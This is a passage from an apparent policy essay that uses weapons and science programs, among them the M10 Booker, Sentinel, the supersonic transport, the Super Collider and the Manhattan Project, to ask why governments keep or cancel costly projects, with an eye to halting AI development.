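|---|---|---|
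| A mistake about sunk costs | Comparing only future costs and benefits | Continue, if they make the same mistake |
| Fear of blame | Giving the decision to someone who did not approve the project | Stop, if the project is a bad one |
| Little left to pay | A fall in the project's value or a rise in its remaining cost | Continue, unless one of these has happened |

These reasons overlap. A new leader may still worry about looking wasteful, and an official who fears blame will usually claim that the project is almost finished. But the distinction matters for AI because legislators voting on a halt would mostly be judging other people's investments, and so would have less to admit than the executives who made them. Fear of blame would therefore be a bigger obstacle to a company's voluntary halt than to one required by law.

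### The M10 Booker

The US Army's M10 Booker, which GAO recently listed as ended, is a useful test because the official who cancelled the program blamed the sunk cost fallacy for keeping it going.

The US Army first envisioned the M10 Booker as a light tank that aircraft could drop alongside infantry. According to *M10 Booker*, a critique by the campaign group Citizens Against Government Waste, an Army council abandoned the airdrop requirement in 2015. The final vehicle weighed around 40 tonnes. *The Booker dilemma inside US Army transformation* reports that when the 101st Airborne Division received its first Bookers in 2024, it found that eight of the 11 bridges at Fort Campbell could not carry them.

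In June 2025 the Army terminated the M10 Booker production contract, which covered up to 96 vehicles. It also dropped its plans to issue the vehicle to troops. The U.S. Army's *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles* (2025) cited "current world events" and a broader plan to transform the service. The Army had already completed live-fire and operational tests, according to *M10 Booker*, an assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. The Booker counts as a cancellation even though the factory had begun low-rate production.

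Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll called the program "a classic example of sunk cost fallacy". In an interview published by Army Times, he said that in the past the Army would have kept buying a vehicle it didn't much like and "just made it work."

That may be true of the program's later years, but sunk costs can't explain how it began. The Army gave up the airdrop requirement three years before it launched the acquisition program in 2018, when there was little spending to protect. According to National Security Journal, Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, instead blamed the requirements process, which he said had created "so much inertia that the Army couldn't get out of its own way". Neither official was describing their own decision to continue. Driscoll took office only in February 2025, so he could criticize earlier decisions with little risk to himself.

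Well over half of the program's planned money was also still unspent, so the Army could not justify continuing on the grounds that the program was nearly paid for. Army Times reports that the Army had planned to spend more than $4 billion on between 362 and 504 vehicles. It had spent at least $1 billion on building them and between $349 million and $460 million on research and development. The Army could expect large savings by stopping before full-rate production, and it planned to ask to use the remaining 2025 funds for other equipment.

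Meanwhile, the vehicle's expected value had fallen. *The Modernization Dilemma*, a Naval Postgraduate School study by Blakesleay, Brittingham and Heath, acknowledges the vehicle's weight and technical problems but identifies strategic obsolescence as the root cause of its failure. The war in Ukraine suggested to them that thinly armored light tanks could not withstand modern munitions and drone swarms. If they are right, the decision rule favored stopping for a reason unrelated to past spending.

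New leadership and a new view of the battlefield arrived together, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more. The weight problem alone had not been enough to end the program. Leadership probably helped, because Driscoll had not approved the Booker and could say openly that the Army had got it wrong. The May 2025 memo that ended the Booker also ended several other programs, which suggests that the Army had changed its general priorities rather than reassessed one vehicle. It also meant that the Booker's supporters were not the only ones losing a program.

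Blakesleay and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing whether the threat that justified a program still exists. Such a review would refocus the decision on V and might allow an organization to stop the program without waiting for a new leader. It would work less well if the reviewers had approved the program themselves, given the bias that Schultze found.

### Chevaline

Britain's Chevaline program survived changes of leadership and a steep rise in cost. The secret 1970s project added decoys to Polaris submarine missiles and made their warheads harder to destroy, to help the warheads get past the defenses around Moscow. Its estimated cost rose from about £175 million in 1972 to about £1 billion by January 1980, when Defence Secretary Francis Pym revealed the program to Parliament. Inflation accounted for part of the increase. Chevaline entered service in 1982.

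Labour kept the program going when it replaced the Conservatives in government in 1974, and the Conservatives did the same when they returned in 1979. Incoming ministers had not made the original decision, so a wish to defend it can't fully explain why they continued. They might still have feared blame for wasting the money, but the public could not have blamed them for continuing or cancelling the program while it stayed secret.

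Secrecy probably mattered more by limiting scrutiny. In 1982 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized the Ministry of Defence for failing to keep Parliament informed of the costs. Members of Parliament could not challenge low estimates they had never seen. If each review understated the remaining cost, ministers could have decided reasonably every time and still ended up with a program far more expensive than any of them would have approved at the start.

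The biggest difference between Chevaline and the Booker may have been that the US Army had come to doubt its vehicle was useful, while successive British governments still wanted to be able to threaten Moscow. A minister who shared that aim in the late 1970s, when much of the money had already been spent, could have had a good case for finishing Chevaline even if starting it had been a mistake.

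## Jobs, contractors and legislators

Chevaline was secret, but most large programs are public, and the people and firms that earn money from them can press politicians to continue them. This pressure can keep a program going even if nobody makes a mistake about sunk costs.

### How a wasteful program can win a majority

Evans (2011) defines pork-barrel spending as divisible benefits aimed at particular places, such as states or congressional districts, at a cost that everyone shares. Suppose a program costs $4.35 billion a year and produces nothing useful. If taxpayers in the 435 districts of the House of Representatives share the cost equally, each district pays $10 million, or about $13 per resident. If 100 districts get all the contracts, each receives $43.5 million of work. Few people in the other districts will write to their representative about $13, but workers whose jobs depend on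 the program have a strong reason to.

Representatives from a hundred districts can't win a vote in the House, so the main contractor has a reason to place subcontracts in more districts. If 218 districts, a bare majority, shared the work equally, each would receive about $20 million, twice what it paid. Most representatives could then truthfully say that their district received more than it paid, even though the country as a whole got nothing for its money.

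Legislators can also build a majority by trading votes. In a three-member legislature, for example, each member might want a local project that would bring their district $7 million in benefits and cost $9 million, split equally among the three districts. Any one project would fail by two votes to one, because the other two districts would each pay $3 million and gain nothing. But if two members support each other's projects, both pass. Their districts each pay $6 million and gain $7 million, while the third pays $6 million and gains nothing. Together, the three districts lose $4 million. Neither of the two members can later oppose the other's project without risking their own.

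### The iron triangle

*The Politics of Defense Contracting* (1981), a study of eight large contractors by the defense policy analyst Gordon Adams, describes the alliance behind American weapons programs as an "iron triangle" of contractors, the military and the members of Congress who oversee defense. The military buys weapons from the contractors. Contractors give legislators campaign money and jobs for their voters, and legislators give the military its budget. Officers and officials also move into jobs with contractors, and some move back. Adams argued that the three groups come to share a view of what the country needs and shut out people who might question it.

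The iron triangle model works best when all three groups want the same weapon. But the military services compete with one another for money, and a service may give up one program to protect another. McNicol and colleagues found that the Pentagon itself initiated more than three quarters of the cancellations of major weapons programs, so the triangle can't be as rigid as its name suggests. Cases where one group wants to stop a program are a harder test of the model.

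### Why support may grow once work begins

In *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll argued that projects to commercialize a new technology are not very attractive as pork at first. Once a project has begun, however, politicians have reasons to rush the research and start building, and to continue after they know that the likely benefits won't cover the costs. They also tend to redefine the project's goals so that commercial success matters less.

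Jobs make a project harder to stop once it has started. Beforehand, nobody knows who would miss out on a job if the project didn't go ahead, but afterwards the jobs belong to particular people in particular districts. Questions about costs and benefits therefore carry the most weight in the first debate over whether to have a program at all, according to The American Prospect's summary of the argument.

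*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines six federal programs, including the supersonic transport, the space shuttle and the breeder reactor. Cohen called four of the six failures in an interview with Michaud (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*). In her view, a research program can succeed without making money, even by showing that an idea won't work, as long as the government then changes course, which it did not do in those four cases.

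Cohen also said that researchers with small projects fear losing their funding, so they have an incentive to make a project so big that it becomes "a monster in its own right". If so, some programs are large partly because their supporters wanted them to be hard to stop.

The theory predicts that a government will stop bad projects too late rather than never, and the difference matters for the five programs below.

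| Program | Money | Who wanted to stop it | Who resisted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-22 Osprey aircraft | $1.7 billion development contract | Defense Secretary Cheney | Congress, Marine Corps, contractors | Survived |
| Sentinel missile | $141 billion estimated total | Some legislators and analysts | Pentagon, missile-state senators, contractor | Continuing |
| Supersonic transport | Nearly $1 billion spent | Environmentalists, economists, some senators | White House, aviation agency, Boeing | Cancelled 1971 |
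| Clinch River reactor | Well over $1 billion spent | President Carter, then a left-right coalition | Senator Baker, Energy Department, nuclear industry | Cancelled 1983 |
| Super Collider | About $2 billion spent | House majority, some physicists | White House, Senate, Texas | Cancelled 1993 |

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. The Navy signed the development contract in 1986 with Bell, which had its main plant in Texas, and Boeing, which did its share of the work near Philadelphia. In 1989 Dick Cheney removed the aircraft from the defense budget. He thought it cost too much for carrying Marines ashore, a narrow mission that helicopters could perform.

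Congress restored the V-22's funding every year. Representatives from Pennsylvania and Texas led the campaign, with help from the contractors and their many suppliers, and Marine Corps leaders let Congress know they still wanted the aircraft. When Cheney declined to spend the money, Congress's auditors concluded that he was unlawfully withholding it. He gave way in 1992, when Bill Clinton, the Democratic presidential candidate, had endorsed the V-22. The aircraft entered combat service in 2007.

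This is the clearest case of a constituency defeating an official who wanted to end a program, but there were also good arguments for the V-22 itself. In 1990 the Institute for Defense Analyses reported, in an independent study requested by Congress, that the V-22 would do the job more cost-effectively than helicopters. Legislators who wanted to protect jobs could cite the study, which also gave those with no plants to protect a reason to join them. Cheney also lacked full support within the Pentagon, because the service that would fly the aircraft disagreed with him.

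### Sentinel

Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the land-based nuclear missile that the United States has deployed since 1970. Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, gives the original 2020 estimate as $77.7 billion. The Air Force reported a critical cost breach in January 2024, and the Department of Defense certified the program that July at an estimated $140.9 billion, 81% above the original estimate. GAO's annual assessment gives a lower estimate of $129 billion for the same program. Arms Control Today, in *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, calculated a total of about $202 billion after allowing for future inflation.

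The Pentagon also withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many of them too old or too expensive to upgrade. It now plans to build 450 new ones, up to 120 of them on land it would have to acquire, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026).

Work on Sentinel continued while the program was formally awaiting a decision, so the number of people with a stake in it has grown. Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026) reported in February that construction had begun, although the Pentagon did not know the new price. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the cost figures were still not ready. Sentinel's 2026 budget nevertheless rose from a planned $4.3 billion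 to $5.3 billion, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent*. On December 1, Singsit (2026) reported in *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract* that the Air Force had awarded Amentum up to $5.24 billion of engineering work across its land-based missile programs. Four days later, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that renewed approval for full development was close.

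Responsible Statecraft's *Firing nuclear missiles from the pork barrel*, a critical account, credits much of this to the Senate ICBM Coalition, a group of senators from Montana, Wyoming, North Dakota and Utah, states that host or support missile bases. In 2006 the coalition won an amendment that cut ten years from the Minuteman's planned life, so a replacement would be needed sooner. It later used its votes on an arms treaty with Russia to win a promise from President Obama to modernize or replace each part of the nuclear force. In 2019 its allies in the House helped defeat a proposal to study extending the Minuteman's life. Between 2012 and 2020, coalition members received $1.2 million from Sentinel's main contractor, Northrop Grumman, and its subsidiaries.

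The Pentagon wanted Sentinel, whereas the V-22's supporters had to overcome a hostile defense secretary. Officials cited the modernization of rival nuclear forces, and they might well have certified Sentinel without any pressure from the missile states.

The senators had more influence over the alternatives. To certify Sentinel, the Pentagon had to find that no cheaper option could adequately meet the military's requirements. Since the 2017 defense act, Congress has required at least 400 land-based missiles on alert, and the 2026 act also required at least 450 silos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A smaller force might have cost much less, but the 400-missile rule already excluded it. Representative John Garamendi, a leading critic, complained that the review did not cover whether the country needed so many land-based missiles.

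Delays to Sentinel may force the Air Force to operate the Minuteman through 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). This suggests that the Pentagon had time to consider other options. GAO warns of parts shortages and other risks, however, so the Minuteman may not be able to replace Sentinel permanently.

### The supersonic transport

President Kennedy committed the government in 1963 to developing a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract, and the program's supporters included both senators from its home state of Washington, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, who chaired committees or subcommittees that controlled billions of dollars of other spending. After 19 senators voted against the program in 1967, Magnuson boasted that he could have won half of them over if he had needed to.

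*The Supersonic Transport*, a case history by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes how badly the project was going by then. Boeing's design had grown to more than twice the weight Kennedy had proposed. The plane would be noisier on takeoff than any existing jet, and its sonic boom would hit a strip of ground tens of miles wide. President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. Both were unfavorable, and one recommended ending the program, but Nixon continued it, and Congress approved the money that year by a large margin.

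Support then collapsed within about 15 months. In 1970 the program survived a House vote by only 176 to 172. The Senate rejected it 52 to 41 that December, and both houses ended it in March 1971.

Opponents of the American supersonic transport had spent years organizing. William Shurcliff, a physicist working mostly in his spare time, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and built it up to about 4,000 members. A broader coalition later recruited 15 prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to explain why they opposed the program. Environmentalists also made it an issue in the 1970 elections, and many senators who had voted for it had to promise voters they would now oppose it.

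The coalition attacked the jobs argument. The Transportation Department had sent each member of Congress a map showing how much their state could expect in subcontracts. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, drew a map that also counted taxes. It made the small losses visible, showing that all but a few states would pay in more than they got back. The contracts were much closer to the 100-district case in the earlier example than to the 218-district case.

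Magnuson and Jackson called in favors, but this no longer worked. An aide said vote trading works when an issue attracts little attention, but not when the whole country is watching.

Historians disagree about which argument mattered most. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers sonic booms the key to the opponents' victory. Primack and von Hippel accept that environmental harm first drew national attention but think Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. The two explanations are compatible. To calm the public, the administration promised in 1969 that the plane would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. But officials had often assumed such flights when estimating sales, so the promise made the plane a worse investment.

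Fear of the Concorde, the rival British-French airliner, had also protected the program from its critics for years. Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, argues that the program might have collapsed long before 1971 without this fear.

### The Clinch River breeder reactor

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. In the 1960s American officials expected demand for electricity to grow quickly and uranium to run short, so they planned a demonstration breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee. Cohen said in the interview that by 1975 neither expectation still held, but the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years. As its estimated cost grew, officials cut the research that might have made a later breeder more useful.

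From 1977, President Carter tried to stop the Clinch River breeder reactor because plutonium from breeders could help other countries make nuclear weapons. Congress kept funding it. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, writes that most House members had received public works for their districts in exchange for their votes, and that others feared for their own projects if they changed sides. Howard Baker of Tennessee, who became majority leader in 1981, protected the reactor in the Senate.

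Sokolski worked to end the Clinch River reactor project, first at the Heritage Foundation and then for a Republican senator, and may overstate the importance of events he took part in. By his account, the turning point came in 1981, when Heritage switched sides and made it possible for conservatives to join an opposition that had been almost entirely environmentally minded Democrats. The project's constituency was also less united than it looked. A senior executive at a company that built conventional reactors secretly helped the opponents because he feared that Clinch River would make the whole industry dependent on subsidies.

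The reactor's cost gave wavering senators a reason to withdraw their support. Sokolski says the latest projections were about 20 times the original estimate. He graphed the Energy Department's own forecasts, which in every year from 1971 to 1983 put the reactor about seven years and at least $2.1 billion from completion. The graph undermined any claim that the reactor was nearly paid for. Supporters had answered every earlier argument that opponents placed in the Congressional Record, but they did not answer this one.

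The Senate voted 56 to 40 to end Clinch River in October 1983, with 16 former supporters providing the margin. A month earlier, Cohen and Noll had presented a paper that used the reactor as an example of a project that politics kept alive too long. Their theory predicts the eight years of delay, so it survives the cancellation, but the cancellation shows that a program can look politically secure shortly before it ends.

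### The Superconducting Super Collider

About half the states competed to host the Super Collider, which gave their legislators a reason to support it. After the government chose Texas in 1988, most of the other states had little to gain, although the project's managers placed contracts in nearly all of them.

This is almost the reverse of Cohen and Noll's pattern. Potential jobs attracted more support than actual ones, because many states could hope for jobs that mostly went to one. Starting a project strengthens its political support only if the resulting work reaches enough districts.

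The collider's estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993, and most of the foreign contributions that supporters had promised did not arrive. The House voted to end the project in 1992, but the Senate restored its funding. By the next summer the project had lost several powerful supporters. President Bush, a Texan, had left office, and Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas had moved to the Treasury. President Clinton supported the project less energetically than Bush had, and many new House members had campaigned on reducing the deficit.

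On June 23, 1993, the House voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station, another costly science project. The next day the same legislators, facing the same deficit, voted 280 to 150 to end the Super Collider. The Senate tried again to save the collider, but the House refused to give way in October. The station's work was spread over more large centers and contractors, which fits the constituency theory. But the station also had foreign partners and NASA behind it, so jobs may explain only part of the difference.

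Scientists were divided too. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids, told Congress that the collider would take money from fields that were at least as valuable. Legislators could therefore oppose the collider without seeming to oppose science.

### Do defense jobs predict votes?

Five well-known cases can't show how often jobs decide a vote. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing legislators with many defense jobs in their districts to those with few.

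Kenneth Mayer found in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) that legislators' general political views predicted their votes on weapons much better than local contracts did. Conservatives tended to support a weapon even if their districts gained nothing from it, and liberals often opposed weapons programs that employed their own voters. This seriously weakens the simple version of the theory, in which contractors win a majority by spreading work across districts.

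Finding that jobs have little effect on legislators' votes doesn't show that jobs are unimportant. Districts with many defense workers may elect people who favor military spending in general, so some of the effect of jobs will look like ideology. And if a contractor places work in nearly every district, nearly every legislator has a similar reason to vote yes, so a comparison between legislators would find little effect however much the jobs mattered. Small effects can also decide close votes. Three representatives changing sides would have reversed the 1970 House vote on the supersonic transport, and one changing sides would have ended the space station.

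In *Congress and Defense Spending* (2002), Barry Rundquist and Thomas Carsey found that places with members on the defense committees tended to receive more military contracts, and that places with many contracts tended to get members onto those committees. The legislators who write the defense budget are therefore more likely than others to represent a program's beneficiaries. Few of their decisions reach a vote of the whole chamber, so studies of such votes would miss this influence.

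In *The American Warfare State* (2014), Rebecca Thorpe measured how much local economies depended on defense spending, not just how many dollars they received. A $50 million contract matters far more in a rural area with one large employer than in Los Angeles. Thorpe found that legislators from dependent areas were more likely to support high military spending, after controlling for party and ideology. The four states of the ICBM Coalition are good examples of dependent areas.

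Together these studies suggest that jobs strongly motivate a minority of legislators, who often hold the committee seats that matter most, while most others vote on their general views. This minority can usually protect a program that few other people care about, but it has much less influence once the rest of Congress has a reason to pay attention.

### What defeated the constituencies

That happened in all three cancellations. Opponents had organized well enough to make the program a national issue, and its cost had become hard to defend in a tight budget. Each program had also lost part of its original rationale. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and the Cold War, which had helped justify large prestige projects, ended before the vote on the Super Collider. By 1971 fewer Americans saw every foreign technical achievement as a threat to national security. Because these conditions occurred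 together, the cases can't show whether any one alone would have been enough.

Competitors also mattered. Other scientists wanted the Super Collider's funds, and a reactor builder thought Clinch River would harm his business. People like these know the subject and have a lasting interest in the outcome, unlike taxpayers who would each save $13.

The comparison has a large flaw, however, because customers may explain the difference better than jobs do. Both surviving programs are weapons that a military service wanted to use, while the three cancelled programs were civilian and had no committed customer. Airlines and electric utilities had left most of the cost and risk of the transport and the reactor to the government. The M10 Booker is consistent with this explanation, since the Army ended it after losing interest.

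All three cancelled programs also needed new money from Congress every year, so their opponents had to win only once to end them. Privately funded AI development, however, continues unless a government acts. Its supporters would need only to block a new law, which a determined minority in Congress can often do.

### Are widely spread contracts a sign of trouble?

A skeptic might say that this account reverses cause and effect. Managers can defend a sound program on its merits, so if they start handing out subcontracts and talking about jobs, the program may already be in danger. The supersonic transport fits this description. The Nixon administration increasingly emphasized jobs as the technical case weakened, and many observers came to see the plane as expensive welfare for a depressed industry.

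But spreading contracts could be a sign that a program is in trouble and still help it survive, just as people who take medicine are sicker than average even when the medicine works. If endangered programs spread their work most widely, a simple comparison would make the tactic look less effective than it is. The comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because very large programs need many suppliers, wherever those are, and are often the ones the military wants most. They would tend to survive even if the location of the work made no difference.

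Timing helps to separate these explanations. Bell and Boeing had plants in Texas and Pennsylvania before Cheney tried to end the V-22, so its core support can't have been built in response to his decision. Sentinel's missile bases date from the 1960s, decades before the program. In both cases the jobs existed before the program was threatened, and legislators from those places led its defense. The Super Collider's managers, by contrast, spread contracts across the country after most states had lost their main reason to support the project, and this did not save it.

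## Agencies that keep programs alive, and agencies that end them

The agency that runs a program has its own reasons to continue it, whatever contractors and legislators want. The program gives the agency a mission, staff and a budget, which it could lose if the program ends. Bureaucratic momentum is the tendency of organizations built around a program to keep it going after its original purpose weakens.

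If an agency mainly wants to keep its staff and budget, it should be willing to give up an old program when the government offers it a new mission of the same size. An official who can't bear to write off past spending would still object, and so would a town whose factory had no part in the new work. In 1958, three years after a polio vaccine became available, the American charity that had paid for much of the research took up birth defects and kept its national network of volunteers.

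Agencies and contractors usually want the same thing, so their influence is hard to separate, but they sometimes disagree. *The Jet Makers*, a history of the aerospace industry, describes how the US Navy kept ordering the F3H fighter with an inadequate engine in the early 1950s. McDonnell, which built the aircraft, advised against it, but the Navy persisted until the fighter had caused several deaths. Pressure from the contractor can't explain the Navy's persistence, although wartime haste might.

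### Bureaucratic politics, follow-on contracts and technological momentum

*Essence of Decision* (1971), political scientist Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, argued that many government decisions result from bargaining among officials rather than one person's plan. What officials want depends heavily on the posts they hold. This theory, known as bureaucratic politics, predicts that a program's fate can change when a new official takes over a post or the decision moves to a different office, even if the program is no better or worse than before. The theory is easy to misuse because almost any outcome looks like the result of bargaining in hindsight.

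The early US Air Force fits the theory fairly well. From 1947, boards of senior generals made the final decisions about what to buy. According to *The Jet Makers*, officers needed experience with big bombers to reach that level, and the boards' purchases reflected those officers' outlook. In 1952 an official outside the services, W. L. Campbell, listed 12 types of military aircraft he considered obsolescent or redundant. The Pentagon immediately defended the aircraft, then quietly adopted some of his recommendations. Further cuts came only because Defense Secretary Robert Lovett insisted.

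In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*, the political scientist James Kurth (1972) named the "follow-on imperative", by which a major production line that is about to run out of work receives a new contract, usually for something similar. In October 1962, for example, General Dynamics delivered the last B-58 bomber from its plant in Fort Worth, Texas. The next month the Pentagon chose the company to build the F-111, although the officers who compared the bids had preferred Boeing's.

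Kurth's theory is partly about the workers and shareholders who gain from the new contract. But the military also has an interest in keeping a skilled workforce together for the next weapon. If the theory is right, a government can end a weapon program fairly easily when another follows it on the same production line, but closing the line is much harder.

Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, tested this idea and several others against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. Follow-on contracts and a "bail-out imperative" to rescue firms in trouble explained many of the decisions. Strategy and the interests of agencies explained the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile better than either of these did. Kurth concluded that no single theory was enough.

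The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for something broader. In a 1969 article he described how German chemists and engineers learned to make ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. After the First World War, their company needed new uses for its experts and equipment, so it moved on to methanol and then to gasoline made from coal. The gasoline cost too much to compete, and in 1933 the company obtained a guaranteed market from the Nazi government.

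Hughes later argued that society shapes a technological system most easily while the system is young. Once the system has equipment, trained specialists and organizations that depend on it, it has more influence on society than society has on it. Allison's theory suggests that a new minister could end a large, old program, while Hughes's suggests that the minister would probably make little difference. Hughes did think, though, that a big enough outside shock could change a mature system's direction.

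### The Manhattan Project after Germany

The United States began work on the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 an American intelligence mission had found that the German effort had made almost no progress. The Manhattan Project continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

*“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) argues that the project had by then acquired a momentum "independent of anything Germany was or was not doing". It could still have stopped, since in early December 1944 large-scale separation of plutonium had not begun and the project was nowhere near having enough enriched uranium for a bomb (Makhijani, 2003, *Nuclear Targeting*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, responded to the news about Germany by speeding up the work.

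Officials also worried about how they would account for the money. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, dated February 25, 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) described a growing restlessness in Congress. The project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and Congress had heard rumors of great waste but could learn nothing officially. Representative Albert Engel was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for now.

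A week later James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that if the bomb failed, the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". He observed that even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit that it had failed, and he proposed a review by scientists who had no stake in this one. Fear of blame can keep a failing project going, but here it also led a senior official to question whether the project should continue at its existing scale.

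By May 1945 Byrnes was concerned with showing results. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort, visited him that month to warn that using the bomb, or even testing it, could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that Byrnes replied that the government had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know "what we got for the money spent". Byrnes asked how, without results, anyone could persuade Congress to pay for more atomic research. He also thought that a display of American power might make the Soviets easier to deal with.

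Szilard's account is the main evidence for this exchange, and he gave it about 15 years later, after years of campaigning against nuclear weapons. But it agrees with what Byrnes had written to Roosevelt in March. It also shows that officials weren't the only people concerned about an organization's future, since Szilard and his companions had come partly to ask the government to keep the project's research teams together after the war.

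Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, did leave. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and he asked to go home to Britain when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, taken from a 1985 essay, he also recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, and *Joseph Rotblat*, a profile from the US Energy Department's OSTI, gives a different version.

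His departure may also have been more complicated than he made it sound. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argued that the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves was uneasy about foreign scientists who might take secrets home, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

Rotblat later asked colleagues who shared his concern about Germany why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the project's scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit the news about Germany so that scientists would keep working.

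A simpler explanation could also account for all of this: the United States was still at war. Rotblat's purpose had been to deter Germany, but from early on the government also saw the bomb as a possible way to win the war. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told him that using it successfully might decide the war. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed where to drop the first bomb, and generally favored a Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific. The members reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Later that year the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, which the military never intended to use in Europe.

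The 1943 meeting is weaker evidence than it might seem. Makhijani described it in 2003 as a decision to rule out Germany, but in 1995 he had called it "surely a blue-sky exercise", held long before anyone could know when a bomb would be ready. Even so, officials were thinking about Japan well before the German threat disappeared. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that, "after mature consideration", they might use the bomb against Japan. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that the bomb's first purpose was to win the war sooner.

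The war with Japan is therefore enough to explain why the project continued until August 1945. Even an official who ignored the money already spent would have had a strong reason to finish a weapon that was months away and might end the war. Only a Japanese surrender before the bomb was ready could have shown whether the project would continue on momentum alone.

Momentum may better explain why so few people raised the question. The Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* quotes Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, as saying he never heard a responsible member of the government suggest leaving the weapon unused. Szilard saw no sign that senior officials were seriously discussing what the project would be for once Germany was beaten, and secrecy left him almost nobody to ask. But officials also have little reason to debate a weapon they all agree they need. According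 to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard himself had argued in January 1944 that the public would not understand the bomb's power unless it was used in the war.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The American attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft lasted 15 years without producing one. Unlike the Manhattan Project, it had no deadline and was not driven by a war.

The Army Air Forces began work on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946. Such a plane could in theory stay in the air for days and reach any target without refueling. But the crew would need heavy shielding from radiation, the reactor would have to run extremely hot to drive a jet engine, and a crash could contaminate the surrounding area. In 1948 a group of scientists meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that nuclear flight would take about 15 years and $1 billion.

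Several organizations had reasons to keep the nuclear-powered aircraft program going. For the Air Force's bomber generals, the aircraft offered a future for the kind of flying they had built their careers on. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the reactors, gained another use for them, and the congressional committee that oversaw the commission promoted the project enthusiastically. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney each worked on a different engine. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson cut the program sharply in 1953, but it recovered within about two years. A false report in 1958 that the Soviets were already flying such an aircraft also helped keep it alive.

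The engineers also had enough success to encourage their supporters. In 1956 a reactor on the ground in Idaho powered a jet engine. A converted B-36 bomber made dozens of flights with a small working reactor on board to test the shielding, though ordinary engines powered the plane.

President Kennedy ended the program on March 28, 1961, less than ten weeks after taking office. He told Congress that after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". He expected that reaching even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. In 1948, the scientists had predicted that the whole effort would cost roughly $1 billion.

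A change of president can't fully explain the cancellation, because Eisenhower's last budget had already proposed halving the work by dropping one of the two engines, without saying which. More importantly, the mission had shrunk by 1961, because the United States had long-range missiles on land and in submarines, and tankers could refuel ordinary bombers in flight. The Air Force was buying its own missiles and had other claims on its budget. Kennedy also left the specialists with work, since the Atomic Energy Commission kept the research on reactors and heat-resistant materials.

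This fits poorly with Hughes's theory, which implies that the program should have been hardest to stop when it was oldest. A defender could reply that the program never became a mature system, because it had no aircraft in service, no trained crews and no bases. Allison's theory fits the case better. The technical problems had been obvious for years, and the program ended when the decision passed to people who had not promised a nuclear bomber.

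### Strategic Computing

The US government has also wound down a large AI program of its own. Between 1983 and 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes the plan as a pyramid in which better chips and faster computers would support software for vision, speech and reasoning, with machine intelligence at the top.

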